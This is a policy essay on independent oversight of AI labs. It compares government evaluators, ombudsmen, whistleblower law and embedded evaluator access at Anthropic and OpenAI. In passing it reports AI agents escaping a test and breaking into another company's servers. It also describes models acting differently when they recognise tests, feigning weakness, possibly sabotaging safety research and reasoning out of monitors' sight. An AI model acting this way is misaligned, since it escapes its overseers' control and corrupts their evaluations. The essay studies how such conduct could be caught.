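A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a direct role in approving the company employees who work on the agency's behalf and banned managers from interfering with them. The FAA also took back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The next month, a group of experts set up under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against these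 employees. After the accident, the FAA's head admitted that the agency had been "too hands-off", and it put more inspectors in Boeing's factories. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates.

An AI inspectorate with a small technical staff would face similar pressure to delegate. It could ask the lab's own researchers to run the difficult tests and then check their paperwork. Even if those researchers were honest, the lab would again be producing most of the evidence about itself.

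### The government bodies that test AI models

Britain, the United States and the EU each have a public body that evaluates frontier models, but only the EU's has legal powers over the labs.

| Body | Legal basis | Funding | Powers over labs | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | About £66 million a year, by its own account | None; labs cooperate voluntarily | Answers to the technology secretary |
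| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the Commerce Department; a House bill would write it into law | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 | None; labs sign voluntary agreements | Answers to the commerce secretary |
| EU AI Office | The EU's AI Act | About €46.5 million at its launch, according to press reports | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can restrict or recall a model and impose fines | Part of the European Commission |

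The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 and has more technical staff than most outside evaluators. Labs have let it test models before release, but it can't require them to. Ministers can also change what it works on. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A government may reasonably choose to concentrate on catastrophic risks, but a minister could remove one of those risks from the institute's work just as easily.

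CAISI is the American counterpart. It had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Hatheway notes that it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" within the government, an unusual description for an inspectorate. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced a bill in June to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology took over as acting director.

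By November the body had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was still "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently begun informally supervising some of the center's officials, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

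The EU AI Office is the closest of the three to an inspectorate. It can require a company to hand over documents and give access to a model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses, or breaks the rules for general-purpose models, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, so the office doesn't rely only on its own staff to notice problems.

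These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little record to judge. The AI Act also deals mainly with models that companies put on the EU market, and a lab could do much of its riskiest work with models it never sells there. The act does not place a permanent inspector inside any lab, so the office will probably learn about most problems from documents, tests and the companies' own reports.

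A lack of expertise may limit the Commission more than the law does. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety. This is a sensible way to start, but it leaves a public regulator relying on evaluators, such as METR, that depend on the labs for access.

### A mandatory test with no power to block

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

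Khan examined the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan argues that without the power to withhold permission, CAISI would be a well-funded government red team attached to a disclosure rule. For most risks, Khan thinks that bad publicity before release and liability afterwards could work. Both are weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one.

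The deadline makes this weakness worse, because the test would constrain labs less when CAISI was busy. Drug regulators also have deadlines, but a drug company can't start selling a new drug just because the regulator misses one.

A lab that was nervous about its results could exploit the rule by submitting its model in a busy week. Suppose CAISI has 30 days to evaluate each model and employs three teams, each of which needs all 30 days to test one model. Together they can test about 36 models a year, enough for five labs that each release six. But if four labs each submit a model in the same week, one of those models will reach the public untested.

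Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of models it has to test, or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. An extension seems better, because nobody can predict exactly when labs will release models. It would also give labs a reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget, since staff shortages would then delay them.

The choice of tests matters as much as the deadline. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the labs, and partly from their own measurements, to develop ways of measuring how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could enforce the industry's preferences. This would be subtler than Boeing's arrangement, because the inspectors might do all the testing themselves but use measures the labs had made. Khan would let the labs contribute but have CAISI publish its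 methods, get independent validation and keep the final say.

### Industry capture and political capture

Khan also makes a case for having government employees do the assessments instead of certifying private firms to do them. Certification is useful when there are too many companies for a government to check, but there are only about five frontier labs. A government team would take no fees from the company it assessed, could work closely with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and might be quicker to set up than a new profession of AI auditors. If there were too many models for the government team to assess, Khan would accept a mix of public and private assessors.

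The usual objection is that governments can't hire the right people. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, or $20 million per lab if split among five labs. At the $460,000 per person that AVERI budgeted, that would pay for about 43 people at each lab, more than METR's entire staff. At $2 million per person, a plausible cost for researchers whom the labs also want, the same money would pay for ten people per lab. Special hiring rules could speed up recruitment but would not close the pay gap.

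Britain's experience with recruitment is fairly encouraging. Its institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist. Some people will accept lower pay for unusual access and a public purpose. But they can go back to industry, and Khan notes that OpenAI's plan lacks specific safeguards against this, such as cooling-off periods and rules on when staff must step aside.

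A government can hire good experts and still steer their work. In September 2026 the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it. Outsiders can't check whether a test was thorough if they don't know what it was supposed to cover.

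None of this proves that the White House changed a result. Close contact with the president's staff could help a small agency get attention and resources. But officials who want American labs to stay ahead of China have a reason to dislike findings that would delay those labs. They could also use an inspection to punish a lab that had annoyed them. Political capture is less predictable than industry capture because it can make the same reviewer too soft on one company and too harsh on another.

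It can also happen faster. The deference Beim described grew out of daily contact and office habits, but a new administration can replace an agency's leaders in a week. Even an established commission is vulnerable. NRC commissioners serve fixed terms, and the law allows the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving such a reason.

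One possible compromise is a self-regulator under government supervision. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering one modelled on FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms, collects fees from them and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could pay its staff more than a government agency and would have some distance from the White House. But it would take advice and money from industry while answering to political appointees, so it could suffer from both industry and political capture.

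Others object to government testing altogether. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's worry about delay is still reasonable, and Hill similarly argues that constant supervision is expensive and can favour large companies that can absorb the cost. Because there are so few frontier labs, the cost to small firms should be manageable if the law clearly exempts them.

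In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. If a statute guaranteed their access, evaluators could have an inspector's right of entry without working for a minister. The government would still have to decide who qualified, so political control would move from the inspection to the choice of inspectors.

Industry capture and political capture need different safeguards. Rotation, cooling-off periods and a supervisor based outside the lab make it harder for inspectors to grow too close to the company. Limiting ministers' influence requires rules on budgets, dismissals and the choice of topics. For an AI inspectorate, the legislature could set the budget for five years at a time and list the risks that every inspection must cover. Ministers could add risks to the list but not remove any. The law could also require inspectors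 to report on each lab by a fixed date, so that a government trying to hide bad findings would at least have to explain the delay.

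## Ombudsmen, standing reviewers and complaints from staff

An **ombudsman** is an independent official or body that investigates complaints and usually makes recommendations instead of issuing orders. Its investigations start with someone who already thinks something is wrong, whereas inspectors choose where to look and can spend years looking in the wrong part of a company. The office reads the files, questions the people involved, and publishes a finding and a recommendation. The organisation can reject the recommendation, but it has to do so publicly and give its reasons.

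### Two British ombudsmen

Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman has investigated complaints about government departments since 1967. Members of the public have to send their complaints through an MP. The ombudsman can demand documents, except Cabinet papers, and question witnesses with much the same powers as the High Court. If a department won't remedy an injustice, the ombudsman can lay a special report before Parliament.

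The ombudsman's independence comes mostly from the terms of the job. The ombudsman serves a single term of up to seven years, which can't be renewed. Except in cases of ill health, only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove the ombudsman early, and ministers can't cut the salary in the yearly budget.

In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that a minister needs cogent reasons to reject the ombudsman's findings. Recommendations are easier to reject. In July 2021 the ombudsman found that the pensions department had been too slow to write to women whose state pension age was rising. Nearly three years later, the ombudsman recommended paying them between £1,000 and £2,950 each. The government apologised in December 2024 but refused to pay. A lab could similarly apologise for the wording of a misleading safety claim but keep selling the model.

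The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles consumers' complaints about banks, insurers and other financial firms, has more power. If the consumer accepts its final decision, the firm must obey, up to a limit of more than £400,000. Consumers pay nothing to use the service. Every firm it covers pays a levy, and a firm that attracts more than a few complaints a year also pays a fee for each one, recently £650. The firm owes the fee whether it wins or loses, so the service gains nothing by taking the consumer's side. But the fee gives firms a reason to settle small complaints early, even weak ones.

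Firms can't choose which ombudsman hears a case. The financial regulator approves the service's budget and appoints its board, on terms that must keep the board independent in running the scheme. As with the levies, firms exert most of their remaining influence through the government. After firms complained that the service was behaving like a second regulator, the Treasury proposed in 2025 requiring it to treat a firm's conduct as fair if the firm had followed the regulator's rules.

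The same mix of levy and fees could pay for an AI ombudsman. Fees make sense for users' complaints, but the levy should cover the cost of complaints from staff, because a lab that paid a fee for each one would have a reason to discourage its staff from complaining.

### One outsider with security clearance

Publicity is of limited use to an ombudsman when the files are secret. For terrorism law, Britain gives one person outside government access to classified material. This person, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, is usually a senior barrister who works part-time. The reviewer can start work without a complaint, talks to police, intelligence officers, detainees and campaigners, and reports every year on how the terrorism laws are working. The home secretary must lay the report before Parliament.

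The closest precedent for reviewing an AI lab's claims is a special review from 2016. The government wanted Parliament to confirm the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk, and said that secret evidence proved the powers were necessary. David Anderson, then the reviewer, examined that evidence with a technical expert, an investigator and another barrister. They went through about 60 detailed case studies from the agencies and wrote a public report, which found that the agencies had proved the case for three of the four powers. The report found a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, hacking computers in bulk.

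Readers had to trust Anderson's team about the case studies, but they learned which claim was weaker. A similar review of a lab's risk report would be very useful, even if the public never saw the underlying evidence.

Much depends on who holds the post, because the reviewer has no general legal power to demand documents and relies on custom and the agencies' trust for access. The home secretary appoints the reviewer and decides whether to renew the appointment. Lord Carlile, reviewer for almost ten years, supported the government's attempt to detain terrorism suspects for up to 42 days without charge, which the House of Lords defeated. His successor, Anderson, recommended that judges, not ministers, approve interception warrants, and the government partly accepted this. Both may have been giving their honest opinion, but the government can still choose a reviewer whose opinions it prefers.

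The next reviewer, Max Hill, left after about a year and a half to become the country's chief public prosecutor, and the post stood empty for about seven months. A lab's safety claims would be badly out of date after such a gap. An AI version of the post would need a deputy and some technical staff. A single long term, followed by a ban of some years on working for a lab, would also be better than a renewable one.

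### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known panel of outsiders who review a technology company's own rules. It began work in 2020, and its members include academics, journalists and former politicians. Users of Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, can appeal to the board when they think Meta was wrong to remove a post or leave it up. Meta can also refer cases.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. The company put in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. This protects the Board from punishment after any one decision. But the money will eventually run out, and Meta decides whether to add more, so the Board still has to think about renewal.

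Facebook chose the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs, then picked the other initial members with them. It also appointed the first trustees. The Board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the co-chairs have since joined the body that manages strategy, budget and operations, which leaves less separation between managing the money and deciding cases.

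Meta must obey the Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. The Board also recommends changes to the rules, which Meta may reject, though it has promised to respond publicly within 60 days. By the Board's count, it had made 317 recommendations since 2021. For 74% of these, Meta had implemented the recommendation, was making progress on it, or said it already did what the Board asked.

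That is a respectable figure, but it combines finished work with promises and with things Meta says it was doing anyway. The Board says in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) that it judges implementation by its own method and requires proof from Meta, a practice worth copying for any reviewer. Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025, which covers the recommendations it was still tracking, is less flattering. Of the 89 listed, 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term and two had no further updates. Meta had completed only six of the 43 on policy.

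The division between binding rulings and advice would work badly for AI. A board can fully settle a case by ordering Facebook to restore a post, but ruling that Claude gave a user the wrong answer settles almost nothing, because the next user may get the same answer until Anthropic changes the model. Nearly everything useful that an AI board decided would therefore be advisory.

The Board's biggest difficulty was finding out what Meta was doing. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven. Facebook also failed to mention cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal, until the Board asked whether Trump's account had received special treatment. Facebook then said the programme applied to only a small number of decisions.

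That September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming", and Facebook agreed to ask the Board for advice on the programme. In December 2022 the Board concluded that cross-check seemed designed more for Meta's business interests than for human rights, and made 32 recommendations. Meta accepted 26 in full or in part.

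The Board eventually got changes to a programme that its own cases had barely touched, but the internal documents behind the newspaper's story came from an employee, Frances Haugen. Despite its prominent members, secure trust and direct contact with the company, the Board needed an insider to show it what it was missing.

Meta can also change the rules without asking the Board. In January 2025 it ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily. An AI lab could likewise rewrite its model specification the day after a critical review.

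The Board now wants a role in AI, which Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes as an attempt to extend its influence beyond Meta. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Board member Suzanne Nossel drew on the Board's experience to assess what AI oversight would need, and the Board followed with an open letter to AI companies in October. Its experience with free speech would help it review a model specification, but would help much less with a claim about sabotage or bioweapons, where the evidence is technical and no user has anything to appeal.

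### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to the incident. The dismissals became public on 1 October, two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord and promised to work with outside evaluators.

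OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR.

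The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable, claims that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (quoted in Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Koch helps AI whistleblowers and firmly sides with the researchers.

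Wang's case has less to do with outsiders. OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. Wang says that she was given access for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking a story about the company's models to the press or going beyond their jobs in talking to outsiders. They say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. They fear that the company will use the firings as a reason to end or narrow its work with METR, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

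The two accounts may partly describe the same events. Korbak could have sent METR something because he thought doing so was part of his job, while OpenAI thought it was a breach of confidentiality. If so, both could be sincere when OpenAI says the firing was about handling information and Korbak says it was about talking to METR. Who was right would depend on what he sent and the rules in force that day, and OpenAI has published neither.

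An embedded evaluator depends on staff who answer questions frankly. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal publicly. But even if OpenAI was justified, the next employee who talks to METR will probably be more careful. The lack of an explanation makes this worse because nobody knows what to avoid.

### What the law now protects

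When *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviewed the proposals in August, no federal whistleblower law written for AI staff was in force. Their protection depends on where they work, what job they do and whom they tell.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks, or breaches of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to act |
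| California's general law | All employees | Breaches of any law, including SB 53 | Public authorities, and managers or colleagues able to act |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Public bodies and supervisors |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer or a public authority |
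| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US Senate bill) | AI company employees | Breaches of law, or substantial and specific dangers to the public or national security | The employer or the government |

Under SB 53, as published on FindLaw, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court deciding on a temporary order to protect the employee must consider whether the dismissal would frighten others. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share the reports with directors every quarter, except with any director a report accuses.

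The act also makes it illegal for a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that any employee can therefore safely tell the attorney general that a published safety claim is misleading. This is probably the most useful part of the law for adversarial review, since it lets someone who has seen the private evidence challenge the developer's public claims. The attorney general seems willing to pursue such cases, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

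Employees have less protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. They are covered only if a single incident of a specified kind could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who expects a model to kill 30 people might have no protection. LawAI notes that it is unclear what the attorney general could do about a catastrophic risk if no law had been broken. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, but an employee who sues can also win damages.

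SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. The gap is serious because labs often hire contractors to attack their models and look for faults.

Europe's whistleblower directive covers more people. Since August, it has protected contractors and suppliers who report breaches of the AI Act, although artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to apply it. The EU AI Office also runs a whistleblower tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that people who use it should hear what the office has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Unlike California's attorney general, the office can demand access to the model. However, it is doubtful that the directive could do much for a researcher fired by a lab in San Francisco.

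The federal bill would lower the threshold from catastrophe to a "substantial and specific" danger. Senators have also offered a version as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, and that version would cover contractors too. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, think the amendment is the proposal's best chance of a vote.

### What an outside office would have changed

None of the American laws would clearly have protected Korbak's contact with METR. METR is a private nonprofit, not an authority, and answering an evaluator's questions is not reporting a danger. Whistleblower laws are designed for employees who decide to complain, so they don't fit an employee whose job is to talk to a critic every day.

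If a statute had created an AI ombudsman and let it name METR as one of its investigators, anything Korbak told METR in good faith would have counted as a protected disclosure. If OpenAI had dismissed him over it, OpenAI would have had to prove that it had another reason. Korbak would still have needed to protect some secrets, such as users' private data, but he could have asked the ombudsman in advance what he could disclose.

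The ombudsman could also have found out what happened by reading Korbak's messages to METR and comparing them with the policy in force at the time. Wang's explanation would have been even easier to check, because a request to the IT department leaves a record. The ombudsman could then have published a short finding without revealing the messages. It might well have agreed with OpenAI, but staff would have had more reason to believe its finding than the company's account.

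An outside ombudsman might not have saved anyone's job. One who can only make recommendations can't order a company to take someone back, and SB 53 allows employers to discipline staff for unrelated conduct. The process might also have been slow. Britain's pensions case took years, and a dismissed researcher who needs a reference can't wait that long.

Without such an office, worried staff tend to resign and speak publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to build more powerful AI, and the New York City Council called him to testify. A public resignation gets attention, but the person loses access to the evidence the day they leave, and nobody with authority checks what they say.

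### Faults that nobody reports

How much a complaints office finds depends on how many people know about a fault and how willing they are to report it. If *n* people know, and each independently has a chance *r* of reporting it, the chance that the office hears about it is

1 − (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*

If five people know about a fault and each has a 10% chance of speaking up, the office hears about it 41% of the time. Raising each person's chance to 30% lifts this to 83%, so legal protection can make a large difference even if most people still keep quiet. Their decisions are not independent, however, because one well-publicised dismissal can make all five more cautious at once. If each person's chance falls to 2%, the office hears about fewer than one fault in ten.

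If *n* is zero, protection achieves nothing. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractor conversations for eleven months, and a gap like that produces no complaints until somebody notices it. Users are in a worse position than staff, because someone who gets a subtly biased answer from a chatbot has no reason to suspect it, whereas a bank's customer can tell when a claim has been refused. Even in finance, many people who had been wrongly sold payment protection insurance did not know they had a policy until publicity and claims firms prompted them to check. British firms paid back more than £38 billion.

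Complaints can therefore reveal faults that users can't see, as long as someone on the staff has seen them. They are especially good at revealing deliberate omissions, because somebody had to decide to leave the material out. They can also save a reviewer a lot of searching, since an employee who remembers an odd log file can say where it is. Anthropic went through about 481 million transcripts in its widened search for security incidents.

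Finding faults that no employee has noticed requires someone whose job is to look for them without waiting for a complaint. The European Ombudsman can open inquiries on its own initiative, but Britain's parliamentary ombudsman can't. An AI ombudsman would need the power to do so and enough technical staff to use it. It should also accept complaints from outside researchers, who can find faults without inside knowledge. The academic who found the gap in Facebook's data did so by noticing that the numbers didn't match.

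## Access to models, records and staff

The academic who found the gap in Facebook's data had access to that data, but most of the evidence behind an AI lab's safety claims stays inside the lab. A reviewer can check only what the lab chooses, or is legally required, to make available.

### What each kind of access lets a reviewer check

Anyone with an account can question the **public product**. That is enough to test many of the rules in a model specification, as *SpecEval* did, but not models that the lab keeps for its own use. The lab can also see every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, because outsiders can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results without it. A lab that has logged an evaluator's trick questions could train its next model on them, even by accident.

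Many evaluators get brief access to an unreleased model through the same kind of programming interface (API) that paying developers use. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Some labs also share the model's raw written reasoning, where evaluators can find remarks about possibly being tested or shortcuts that the final answer leaves out.

This access is becoming less informative as models improve, and an evaluator that runs out of hard tasks has to trust the lab's own figures more. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic told it, including scores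 on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one staff member. It used its own tests only as a supplement.

With access to a model's internals, a reviewer can examine the activity inside the model and perhaps retrain a copy. Apollo Research (2026) wants this access because models can tell tests from real use and may behave better in tests. A reviewer could look for the internal signal associated with recognizing a test, suppress it, and see whether the model still behaves well. A little extra training may also reveal that a model can do a task it had pretended to be bad at. These methods are new, and labs have good reason to worry about them because someone who can copy the weights can steal the product.

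**Training records** are the best evidence for claims about why a model behaves as it does, such as OpenAI's claim that training did not reward subversion. They show little about how the company uses the finished model. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. A reviewer needs **internal documents** to check that.

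The private version of Anthropic's August risk report included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitors had responded. Reading them led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitors were weaker than the public version implied, and that two routes by which models could sabotage safety research were riskier. 春夏冬 (2026) describes their reaction in a detailed Japanese news account, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

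Reviewers need **private talks with staff** as well as documents, because documents leave out whatever nobody thought worth writing down. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, METR received existing documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Interviews that the lab arranges are useful, but an engineer is less likely to mention a monitor that keeps failing if a manager approved the meeting and knows who attended.

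### AVERI's four assurance levels

In AVERI's paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on the company's information and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and considers the company as a whole. Auditors take still less for granted at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

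The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the top two levels as technically and organisationally unachievable for now.

The levels only roughly match the kinds of access. Querying a public product alone isn't enough for AAL-1, because the paper's definition of an audit requires non-public information. METR's tests of the Mythos models, which combined early access with some answers from Anthropic, look like AAL-1. AAL-2 would require internal documents, training records and staff interviews from across the company, plus model internals for any claim that depends on them. METR's newer access at Anthropic may be enough for AAL-2, at least for some risks.

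A reviewer with all six kinds of access would still not reach AAL-4, because the lab supplies the accounts, the search tools and the logs. A lab trying to deceive its reviewer could keep a training run off every system the reviewer can see. To rule that out, the reviewer might need an independent record of how the lab's chips were used.

### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. 春夏冬 reports that the team's six members received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment.

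OpenAI's November agreements are narrower because each evaluator gets access only to specific systems for a specific assessment. The terms below come from Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's announcement at length, and from the evaluators' posts.

| Evaluator and host | What it may examine | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, since October | Most internal tools and systems | Largely METR |
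| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models and saved training versions, relevant training data, monitoring records, some staff | Four agreed claims |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly the needs of OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | METR, within that run |
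| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected alignment evaluations, past transcripts, safety case documents | An agreed topic, with OpenAI deciding on extra access |

Goodfire's work seems closer to advice than to adversarial review, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

The access Anthropic gives evaluators also excludes a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic says it withholds architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, a leak would be damaging, and the information rarely matters to a risk assessment. If it does matter, Anthropic says it will share it with explicit internal approval.

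That is reasonable for most questions, but architecture could matter a great deal to a claim that monitors can read a model's reasoning. A new architecture might let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and METR would not know to ask about such a change unless it already suspected one.

Excluding customer data makes claims about misuse hard to check. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers study how people use Claude. The conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the researchers received only aggregated results. This protects users well, but the researchers can't tell whether the summarising software missed something.

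Anthropic also keeps the embedded team's work from the rest of METR, including METR researchers on other Anthropic projects, so colleagues can't easily check the team's conclusions. But labs have reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they tried to reach its internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Working on a lab's own machines should reduce this risk, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists stronger security controls as an advantage of embedding.

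A reviewer can get a lot of evidence without working inside the lab. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report over two months. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions. But an embedded evaluator can also look for documents that nobody thought to send.

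### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them on security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest grounds. Those grounds are legitimate, but a lab could stretch them to keep out a reviewer it found too persistent.

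In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This rule could easily deter an employee from reporting something awkward, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

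OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out a dispute procedure, under which Transluce can take a disagreement over access to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

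The critics are right that this falls short of Altman's pledge. The lack of standards doesn't explain the gap, since Anthropic went further a month earlier without them. OpenAI may still catch up, as it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

### From access to evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, is about how to make sure that access produces useful results. Its title is a good warning about both programmes, because a reviewer with staff-level access can still look in the wrong place or draw a conclusion that the records don't support.

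METR reports that much of the redacted evidence in its October assessment at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it showed overall. More access would not necessarily have helped, because Anthropic's own staff could not settle the question either.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, made related points in October. Reviewers need expertise that suits the system, and inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests only a model may also miss the effect of the surrounding software, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator with full access to a model could therefore still misjudge what the model can do inside the company.

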